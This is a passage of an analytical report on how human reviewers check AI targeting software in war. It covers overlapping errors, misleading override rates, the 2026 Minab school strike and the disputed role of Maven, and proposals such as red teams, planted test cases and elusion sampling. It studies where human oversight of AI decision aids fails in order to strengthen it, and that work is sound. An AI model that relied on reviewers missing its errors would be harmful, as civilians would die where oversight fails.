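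To make those two discoveries, the reviewer has to search all 84 sites that the software left unmarked, which takes 14 hours at ten minutes each. The search finds nobody at 82 of them, so the reviewer will soon learn to expect no civilians at an unmarked site. That expectation is reasonable, because civilians are present at fewer than one in 20 of the unmarked sites, compared with one in five overall, but it is wrong at four of them.

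With the civilian detector, reviewers are also best at catching the error that matters less, the false alarm. The alarm marks a location, so the reviewer can look there and see that the "person" is a fence post. Rejecting that warning lets a lawful attack go ahead sooner, but it doesn't protect anyone. If the reviewer also wrongly dismisses two of the 16 correct warnings, those mistakes offset the benefit of finding civilians by searching at two other sites. An approval step that works well for the target detector may therefore do little good, or even some harm, when the same person applies the same habits to the civilian detector.

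### The chance of catching an error

The cases and examples all follow one formula:

**Chance of catching an error = chance that evidence is available × chance that the reviewer looks at it × chance that the reviewer recognises it and acts**

Each chance applies only when the previous step has succeeded. For example, the chance of looking is the chance that the reviewer looks when there is something to find. With invented values of 90%, 50% and 80%, the reviewer would catch 36% of the errors.

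Because the chances multiply, the result can never be higher than the lowest of them. In this example, training reviewers to recognise everything they look at would raise the result from 36% to 45%, while getting them to look every time would raise it to 72%. If the only evidence is a map that contains the same mistake, the first chance is zero and checking more carefully won't help. The reviewer who rejected 60% of wrong nominations could have had evidence against all of them and overlooked some of it, or had evidence against only 60% and used it perfectly. The rejection rate would be the same in both cases, but more training or time would help only in the first.

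The family and the bus differ mainly in how likely the reviewer is to look. That likelihood also depends on time. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the speed of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

People can also pay attention to the evidence and still misread it. In November 2015, US forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State fighting position in Ramadi, Iraq, and struck the building. Khan reports that the object was a child, who died. An essay in Lawfare describes two strikes in Afghanistan in which operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that their targets were legitimate. A reviewer who starts from the machine's label may make the same kind of mistake, because a blurred shape looks more like a crew member beside an object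 labeled "launcher" than beside one labeled "bus".

Even if someone recognises a civilian, the person approving the strike cannot act on that information unless it reaches them. This may explain some of the cases in Khan's records where civilians were visible but nobody mentioned them before the strike.

### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

The number of software errors a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer's accuracy and on how often the two make the same mistakes. Take again the software that tells launchers from buses correctly 90% of the time, and the operator who does so 80% of the time. In every 100 vehicles, the software gets ten wrong. If the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, the operator will identify eight of those ten correctly, on average. But the operator's 20 mistakes could include all ten of the software's, in which case the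 operator would catch none of them.

| Of 100 vehicles | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Software and operator both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Software's mistakes that the operator catches | 8 | 0 |
| Software's correct labels that the operator rejects | 18 | 10 |

Suppose that, out of 100 vehicles, the software labels 90 correctly and the operator labels 80 correctly, and the operator makes all of the software's errors too. The operator then disagrees with the software about ten vehicles and is wrong about all ten. Testing the operator and the software separately would not reveal this problem. A useful test would measure the operator's accuracy on the vehicles that the software mislabels.

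Real pairs of software and reviewer will usually fall between these extremes, but some of their errors are likely to overlap whenever both depend on the same material. If dust or shadow makes a bus look like a launcher to the software, a person may make the same mistake, and an outdated map can mislead both.

Reviewers have more trouble noticing overlap when one program's output reaches them as evidence for another's. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story produced with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional analyst who must decide whether a man called Christo belongs to an enemy force. The analyst does not speak the local dialect and no translator is free, so the alert comes from a machine translation of a text message containing the words "launching soon". A scoring system then rates Christo seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy. The analyst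 has three minutes to check the evidence, which includes social media posts that software has also translated. Later, drone video arrives with labels from another program.

The analyst seems to have a message, a score, several posts and a video that all support the nomination. But if the translation software handles the dialect badly, it may have misread both the message and the posts, and the score depends partly on those posts. Counting the items that support a nomination is therefore a poor way to judge it. The analyst would do better to ask which items would still support it if one program were wrong. The story is invented, so it cannot show how often one program's errors affect several items.

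Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that a person can check such systems at all. In the institute's *Phase Two of Military AI Has Arrived*, she argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody could sift through them all to see whether its output is wrong. This is convincing for something like Christo's score, because no single observation settles whether a man belongs to an armed group. It is less convincing for a vehicle, because a reviewer who sees a row of windows can tell that the "launcher" is a bus, however many data points went into the label. Reviewers can therefore probably catch more errors about what an object is than about which side a person is on.

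More information does not guarantee an independent check if it all comes from a process that looks for threats. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, the driver of the targeted car reportedly stopped at the office of the aid organisation he worked for. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the US military counted visits to suspected threat locations against a person, but had no matching process for noticing visits to civilian locations that might clear that person. Following the car for longer could therefore add to the suspicion, but was much less likely to remove it.

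### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject, is an incomplete measure of whether human review works. At best, it counts only the commission errors that reviewers avoided. It leaves out the wrong nominations they approved and everything the software failed to flag.

In the example with 1,000 objects, the reviewer rejects 11.4 of 59 nominations under the looser threshold, an override rate of 19%, and three of 35 under the stricter one, or 9%. Under the stricter threshold, the software makes fewer wrong nominations but misses twice as many hostile objects. The override rate does not count the missed objects, so someone watching only that rate would conclude that the software had improved.

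The rejection rate does not show whether the rejections were right. The operator whose mistakes overlap completely with the software's rejects 10% of its labels, and all of those rejections are wrong. A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything.

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Doctors often give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to people with a positive screening result. Suppose they screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer, and the screening test flags 40 of the 50 along with 19 healthy people. If only those 59 people have biopsies, the test appears to have found every cancer rather than 40 out of 50, because the ten people whose cancer it missed had no biopsy. Researchers can correct the figure by also examining some of the people with negative results,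 or by waiting to see who becomes ill.

In targeting, the rough equivalent of waiting is to see whether relatives and monitoring groups report deaths after a strike. Airwars' reports prompted most of the assessments analysed in *"Mistakes" in War*. But the military often checked those reports against the same kind of evidence that had failed to show the civilians before the strike. Khan found that officials regularly dismissed claims because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

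This probably distorts the finding that more than half of the credible cases involved people who entered the area late. Someone who walks into view as the missile lands is much easier to confirm on video than a family inside a building. Late arrivals may therefore make up a larger share of the deaths the military acknowledges than of all the deaths it causes.

Linking deaths to software is harder still. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI. If so, the military cannot work out how often reviewers miss civilians when software nominates the target, or compare that rate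 with strikes where people found the target.

### Checking the surroundings

Besides checking a target's label, military reviewers look at what surrounds the target and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. If they actually search the surroundings, they can catch errors that checking the label cannot.

The US procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) includes a form of unprompted search. An analyst marks out the area that the weapon could affect and looks for civilian objects inside it. The analyst must review any available images for protected places missing from the no-strike list, and cannot ignore a building unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen. If the images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. This search could reveal an unlisted clinic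 next to a launcher.

The procedure can also allow for people whom nobody has seen. For example, if analysts cannot establish how people use a tent near the target, they apply a standard population density for rural housing, so the estimate can be above zero even when the screen shows no one. But these densities can be badly wrong. Lewis and Ilachinski note that war disrupts the routines the densities are based on, that families sometimes hide in buildings in areas of heavy fighting, and that militaries do not correct their models using the results of strikes.

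The estimate would still not include the family by the wall. The Joint Chiefs state that their method does not account for unknown civilians passing through, including people walking down the street. They recommend studying local routines to learn where civilians gather, but this will not predict one family's walk. When time is short, a controller on the ground or an aircraft's crew may make a quicker "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method. They do not require an estimate for some weapons that troops and aircraft fire directly, including aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres.

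Searching the surroundings also does little to protect a civilian building that is itself the nominated target. The analyst has to confirm that someone has positively identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it. The analyst asks whether the building also has a civilian use, which is another chance to notice a mistake, but otherwise assumes the target is the right one.

The Joint Chiefs note that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. Lewis and Ilachinski, drawing on CNA's study of about 2,000 incidents in several wars, put the share in Afghanistan at about half. Even a perfect search around the target would therefore leave about half of the incidents, or more, to whoever checks the target itself.

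A civilian detector could weaken the search as well as help it. Suppose the analyst reviews the 100 sites with the detector's marks already on the screen and copies them into the estimate. The estimate will include civilians at 16 sites but omit those the detector missed at the other four, so the commander will have two documents that both wrongly show no civilians there. An analyst who searches recent images from another source before seeing the marks might find some of the people the detector missed.

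## Which errors led to the strike on the school in Minab?

On the first day of the 2026 war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. The best-supported explanation is that a target database still listed the building as military, about ten years after a fence separated it from a naval base. Officers seem to have acted on that label without checking it against a recent image, which would be an error of commission. But senior commanders reportedly bypassed correct warnings that the intelligence was old, which is not automation bias. AI's role is still disputed, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026.

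### The strike and the investigation

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy. Missiles hit it on the morning of 28 February. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons died in the strike. He had come to collect them after the school phoned parents, and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile struck. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later.

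The missiles probably went where their planners had aimed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the attackers had used accurate guided weapons, which had not gone astray. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

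Sources differ on the death toll. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In a letter, 25 senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, the monitoring group Airwars (2026) reported at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis of 26 November by O'Connor (2026), gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

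President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, but CENTCOM held on to it, and an official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may care whether the public blames analysts, commanders or software.

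The failures they describe are of different kinds.

| Reported failure | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The database still labelled the school as military | A wrong cue, equivalent to a false alarm |
| An analyst's correction never reached the database | Information failure |
| Later reviews left the label unchanged | Commission, if reviewers accepted the label although available images contradicted it |
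| Nothing marked the building as a school | Omission, if reviewers took the lack of a marker as reassurance |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Neither, because the warnings were correct and commanders knew of them |

### A label that used to be right

The school building was originally part of the naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

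The Minab building's label had once been correct, but nobody updated it when the building's use changed. The effect on an officer who reads it years later is the same as in the hypothetical bus example, where software misreads a picture.

The DIA's target database holds thousands of possible enemy locations. According to The Washington Post, each has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry, which for this site was probably the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes the central database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database.

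One of these gaps mattered in Minab. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recognised what this meant, but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so the finding did not reach the people who could act on it. (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) credits the discovery to the tool, but The Decoder and the senators credit a person.)

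The note was not available to the officers choosing targets in 2026, so their failure to consider it was not automation bias. That conclusion would change if anyone responsible for the entry had read the note. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded", which suggests that someone decided not to act on them. The Decoder's account, in which the information never reached commanders, suggests a broken connection.

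### The reviews that changed nothing

Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without updating the database, according to press reports cited by the senators. Kaine goes further, saying that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews are the most likely place to find commission errors, because the reviewers were presumably supposed to check the label.

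Old pictures do not fully explain why the reviewers missed the school. The Decoder, citing an earlier newspaper report, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The play area was already visible on Google Earth in 2017, according to The Washington Post. If both dates are right, anyone who studied the outdated imagery could have seen signs of a school, which were evidence against the label.

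Whether these were commission errors also depends on what the database entry covered, and the reports conflict on this. The New York Times reports that the DIA coded the school building itself as military. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the target as the whole IRGC complex.

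If the school had its own entry in the database, accepting that entry was an error of commission, like accepting the label on the bus. If the database held a single entry for the whole compound, a reviewer who checked whether the navy still used the base would have found that it did, and could have renewed the entry without noticing that one corner had become a school. That error would be closer to one of omission, as in the case of the launcher and the family. The New York Times account has the best support because it comes from people briefed on the investigation, so the error was more likely one of commission.

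### The missing marker and the optional check

Published reports establish that the school was on a target list, but not whether it was also on a no-strike list. Military experts told Albergotti that it would have been removed from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Most likely it was not on the no-strike list. Otherwise, it was on both lists and nobody compared them, which would be a different and more easily avoidable failure.

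If the school had no entry on the no-strike list, a reviewer who checked the list would have found nothing and might have felt reassured. Missing the school in this way would be an error of omission, since evidence of it was available but no cue pointed to that evidence. But no published account describes a reviewer who reasoned this way.

It is also unclear whether CENTCOM vetted this target. Vetting is an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours.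 These people are describing normal practice or what may have happened, so their accounts don't show that anyone vetted this building.

If staff vetted the school and approved it as a target, they missed a chance to catch the wrong label, but if they skipped vetting, the main mistake was the decision not to check.

The wrong label may have weakened another safeguard. The usual search for civilian buildings around each target on the base could have revealed the school, which was on the same block. But an analyst who trusted the database would have mistaken the school for another military building and had no reason to count any children there.

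### Warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings about old intelligence and approved the strike lists anyway. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report that the information "needed to be re-vetted" and that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the CNN report, says that both MIDB and MARS carried clear notices that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list.

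If this account is right, the commanders were like the operator who attacks despite a correct warning about the family, and they made neither error. CNN's sources say the commanders were in a hurry, which suggests they believed the warnings and accepted the risk. Training them to resist automation bias would not have addressed that.

In the commanders' defence, the warnings apparently covered many records and did not single out the school. If, for example, 1,000 targets carried the same warning and ten had become civilian buildings, staff who checked them all would find nothing wrong 990 times and could easily come to treat the warning as a formality.

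However, a basic check would not have taken long. Proper vetting takes much longer than 15 minutes, but that is enough time to spot a playground in a recent image. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Checking one image for each of 1,000 targets, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours, or less than two days for 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery keep dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands.

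The order in which analysts worked is harder to defend. According to Harici, they first updated records of moving targets and places that immediately threatened US forces, and left fixed sites for later. That was a sensible order for checking records, but planners then struck a fixed site on the first day although they had considered it too low a priority to check. The strike could have waited for a check, because a school building can't fire or drive away as a missile launcher can.

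### Did AI contribute?

Eleven days after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. They said the military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound had probably been on a list that the US had built over decades.

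Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is less convincing, because software can catch such a mistake only if someone has set it up to look for one. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the opposite danger, that a system given old DIA labels could pass one on and make it look freshly analysed.

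Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in the campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but it is unclear whether the school was among them.

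In September, a Bloomberg investigation put more of the blame on how people used the software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the findings. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, since overreliance was one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no conclusion.

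Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Adding this safeguard doesn't show that Palantir caused the accident, though Erfan treats it as evidence against the company. The change does suggest that any staff who had relied on Maven for such a check were mistaken about what it did.

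The March and September accounts are compatible, because Albergotti's sources mainly explained where the wrong information came from, while Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it. People could have made the error years earlier, and trust in software could have helped it go unnoticed.

AI could also have contributed without biasing anyone. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. If software lets a headquarters propose more targets than its staff can check, mistakes will get through even if nobody overtrusts the software. A shorter target list or more reviewers might fix that, but better-calibrated trust would not.

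### What would make this automation bias

The reported expectation that Maven would flag old data is the strongest evidence of automation bias in the case, because it suggests that some staff relied on the absence of a warning. But this expectation amounts to automation bias only if it led staff to skip their own checks.

It is also unclear from the two accounts why some staff waited for Maven to flag old intelligence if the databases already did. Perhaps Maven did not display the databases' warnings, so commanders knew about the problem but the people preparing targets did not. That would be a design failure. Or perhaps the same people saw the warnings in the databases and assumed, when Maven showed none, that someone had dealt with them. That would be much closer to an error of omission.

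To decide which errors led to the strike, investigators would need to know how the school got onto the strike list, what each reviewer's screen showed, and whether anyone opened a recent image. System logs would be better evidence than interviews because people can misremember events, as the pilots in Mosier's experiment did. Investigators interviewed service members, but CENTCOM has restricted the results to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources.

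Cohen also reports that, as of early July, the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The third stage could help establish what evidence existed before the strike, though probably not who had looked at it.

Investigators would also need a comparison, because people make this kind of mistake without AI. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site before the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Officers at CENTCOM may have trusted the DIA in the same way, particularly if a person had typed the label into the database by hand. Investigators could take fixed targets from the first day of the war whose records were equally old, and compare those suggested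 by Maven with those from older lists. If staff opened recent images less often for Maven's suggestions, that would be evidence that the software had discouraged them from checking.

### What approval review could have caught

The several people in the approval process did not all have the same chance to catch this error. It was easy to catch by looking at a recent picture, but nearly impossible to catch from the database entry alone.

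| Reviewer | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|
| Analyst checking the entry | A recent satellite image or an internet search |
| Military lawyer | Little, if the file contained only the old classification |
| Senior officer approving the list | The warning that the intelligence was old |
| Specialist in preventing civilian harm | A search for schools and clinics near the base |

The analyst had the best chance of catching the error. According to Harici, a satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the yard. A reviewer with that image would not have needed an older one for comparison, because the children were themselves evidence of a school. The school also had what Just Security calls a "years-long online presence", and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that reviewers with outdated information had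 little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new images, which is true of a reviewer who saw only the file.

Journalists may have found the playground easily because they already knew the building was a school, and the same objection applies to the child in the Kabul video. But the analyst who noticed the change in Minab in 2019 did so before any children had died there. This shows that the change could be noticed without hindsight, though not that most analysts would have noticed it.

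The lawyer and the senior officer relied on information from others. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the mistake. A senior officer approving a long list probably could not have examined every building either, but did not need to, because heeding the warning would have sent the record back to someone who could check it.

CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, Harici reports, and no such specialist reviewed the site, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. ProPublica reports that Trump officials had also sidelined a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths. These specialists might have missed the school too, but looking for civilians whom nobody had flagged was much closer to their job than to that of an officer confirming a list of military targets.

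The attackers may have had a last chance to reconsider between missiles. Just Security reports that after the first one hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents, and the second then hit that room. If so, someone watching the site might have had time to see that it was a school. But in Karyanipak's account, the phone calls came before the first explosion and the other explosions followed within seconds, which would have left no time to look again.

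## Can review be changed to find what was not flagged?

Militaries can probably change review so that reviewers find more of what the software did not flag, but nobody seems to have published a test of the main proposals in real targeting. The best evidence for several of them comes from medicine, airport security and litigation, where the work is different and mistakes are easier to count.

### Searching before seeing the software's output

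Under this proposal, the operator first watches plain video and writes down what the vehicle is, how many people are nearby and where they are. The box and label appear only after that. In the launcher scene, the operator would get one look at the wall before the box drew attention away from it. The rule also helps with the bus, because an operator who has already written "bus" has a reason to question a different label.

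Searching first can prevent only the misses that the software causes. Suppose operators overlook 45 of 100 visible civilians with the software and 30 of 100 on plain video. Searching first could then prevent at most 15 of the 45 misses. Finding the other 30 civilians would take clearer video, more time or another observer.

The evidence borrowed from other settings mostly concerns commission errors. The pathology experts tested by Rosbach and colleagues and the West Point cadets all answered before they saw any advice, and some still abandoned correct answers after seeing it. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so neither measures how much answering first helps.

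The breast-screening study is more discouraging about omission, because its readers were supposed to study each X-ray before looking at the software's marks. Some may still have seen an abnormality and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. A written record of what the reviewer saw first would therefore help only if the reviewer could not quietly delete it. If an operator has noted two figures by a wall and the software shows none, someone should have to look again before the strike goes ahead.

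At two minutes per target, a reviewer with 50 targets would spend 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift on these first looks. A Patriot crew with less than a minute to decide could not do this. The reviewer would still know that the software had nominated something in the scene, and would probably look for a weapon first. Mixing in scenes with no nominated target would weaken that expectation but add work.

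### A separate team that looks for civilians

A second proposal is to assign the search to people who have no part in finding targets. US doctrine calls such a group a red team. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to help avoid misidentifying targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were.

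Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, describe how these specialists watch people going in and out of a building to judge whether it is, say, a headquarters or a school. They also estimate how many civilians are nearby and ask whether a smaller bomb would do. This work addresses errors of both commission and omission, because the specialists test the target's label and also search the surroundings without being prompted.

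Adding a co-pilot made no detectable difference in Skitka's experiment, but those co-pilots did not work independently. A red team should do better if it has its own question to answer and its own sources, such as recent images, local websites or aid groups that know where clinics are. If it only rereads the target file, it will probably repeat the file's mistakes.

The Defense Department's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says Central Command brought red-team analysts and specialists in the civilian environment into its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. It does not say how many strikes the analysts and specialists stopped or changed.

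The other evidence is commanders' opinion. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them whether to cut the civilian-harm programme by 65%, reduce it to a small office in Washington or abolish it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commands chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". These officers had worked with the programme's staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the staff's value to a secretary who disliked the programme. Still, nobody has published a comparison of strikes with and without a red team.

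Crootof (2026) adds in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This suggests that taking care need not make a force less effective, but it does not show that red teams caused either change.

Hegseth cut the programme much further than the commanders had advised.

| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
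|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and supports the commands | About 40 | 9 |

The first two rows come from Defense One and the last from the Department of War. Other counts differ somewhat, with Fadel and Bowman giving the original total as more than 150 and Harici putting Central Command's team at ten. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that officials said in July 2026 that the center still had nine people, who could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

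The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each task until December 2024. The Army then stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a shared database of civilian harm. Losing the database makes the proposal harder to evaluate, because commands need consistent records of who died and why to tell whether a red team is preventing omission errors.

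Even the original team at Central Command could not have examined all 1,000 or more targets attacked on the first day of the Iran war. If each target takes two hours, one person working an eight-hour day can examine four, and a team of 16 can examine 64. A team of that size is better suited to fixed sites, which it can study months ahead, than to vehicles that appear during an operation. The Minab school was a fixed site, so a full team might have had time to find it.

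The Pentagon may rebuild part of the programme. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed 70 full-time staff in April 2026, but Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not approved the proposal. According to Defense One, Colby wrote that these staff would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed. All of that work comes after a strike, so a rebuilt programme might still have few people looking for civilians before one. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

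### Software that marks civilians and protected places

A second detector can supply the missing cue. If software marks the family by the wall, the operator no longer has to find them without a prompt. The Center of Excellence has worked on a related layer for Maven that shows attack planners information about the civilian environment.

The center also built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse this information. In an Army exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate the information by 97%, according to the Department of War. The report gives no figure for accuracy, and the time saved is useful only if staff still notice when the information is wrong.

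A simpler version would automatically compare each target's coordinates with public maps such as Google Maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope such a check could flag anomalies for people to review. This mainly addresses commission errors, because it gives the reviewer evidence that an old label is wrong. It might have worked in Minab, since the school appeared in online business listings.

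Suppose, as in the earlier example of the databases' warnings, that a target list has 1,000 fixed sites and ten have become civilian buildings. The map check flags seven of the ten and 50 sites where nothing is wrong. At 15 minutes each, staff can examine the 57 flagged sites in about 14 hours, compared with 250 hours for the whole list. The other three civilian buildings remain among the 943 unflagged sites.

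Whether the map check helps depends on what staff would have done without it. If they would have checked nothing, it could reduce the number of civilian buildings on the list from ten to three. If they would have opened a recent image of every site and found nine of the ten, relying on the map check instead would leave three on the list rather than one.

Maps are also least useful for people who are not in a listed place. The family walking along the wall will never appear on one, and a home or a new clinic may not either. An enemy could also label an arms depot as a school. Mismatches are still worth checking, but because a label could be false, a person should look into each one instead of letting the map cancel a strike.

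### Showing what nobody has examined

The display can also show where the search is incomplete. It could print the date on each image, shade the areas hidden by trees and roofs, and outline the parts of the scene that neither a person nor the software has searched. It might read "0 people seen; interiors of 12 buildings not visible" instead of "0 civilians". The operator would then have a specific gap to investigate, and would be less likely to assume that no one is there because the display shows no one.

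This is the only proposal that addresses civilians outside the sensor's view. It can warn the operator that nobody knows whether the cellar is empty, although it cannot reveal the family inside. The commander can then wait, use another sensor or assume that people are there. US procedure already requires a similar warning about old images.

Earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt that warnings help. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no detectable difference to the crews in Skitka's study, and commanders reportedly bypassed the database warnings before the Minab strike. Both notices were too general to show anyone where to look. A notice such as "this building last checked in 2016" is more useful because it appears only on some targets and shows which check would clear it.

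Too much shading would have the same weakness as a warning on every record. In a town, roofs hide most people most of the time, so an accurate display could be grey almost everywhere. Designers would have to decide which gaps matter, perhaps starting with buildings inside the area the weapon could affect. They could also track the reviewer's eyes and mark places the reviewer has not looked at, though people can look straight at something without noticing it.

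### Planting test cases

Airports measure what screeners miss by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The software records whether the screener notices each weapon, then tells the screener the answer. A military could test its reviewers the same way, with recorded video known to show civilians that the targeting software did not mark.

Such tests would measure reviewers' miss rate, which an override rate does not show. If reviewers miss the civilians in 18 of 60 test cases, the estimated miss rate is 30%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 43%. That estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to compare two reviewers.

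The tests might also reduce omission errors, because reviewers would find something slightly more often and learn immediately when they had missed something. This benefit is speculative for targeting, and it could disappear if reviewers learned to recognise the tests. For example, if a figure pasted into a video had slightly wrong shadows, they would learn to look for bad editing.

Test cases are riskier in targeting than at an airport. A reviewer could approve a fictional target that is still connected to a weapon, or dismiss a real family as another test. Test cases are safest in a separate queue of recorded missions or in a training exercise. Exercises would need to improve first. The Department of War describes a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically they represent civilians. Troops who practise on an almost empty battlefield get little training in unprompted search, and nobody finds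 out how well they do it.

### Sampling what the software passed over

Random sampling tests the software, unlike planted cases, which test the reviewer. The method comes from litigation, where lawyers use software to search large collections of documents and set aside those that seem irrelevant. They then read a random sample of the documents set aside, a check called elusion testing. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

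Suppose targeting software searches 20,000 one-minute video clips for people and marks people in 2,000 of them. Analysts then search 600 of the 18,000 unmarked clips, chosen at random, and find people in 12.

- The elusion rate is 12 ÷ 600 = 2%.
- The estimated number of unmarked clips with people in them is 2% × 18,000 = 360.
- Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number is probably between about 190 and 620.

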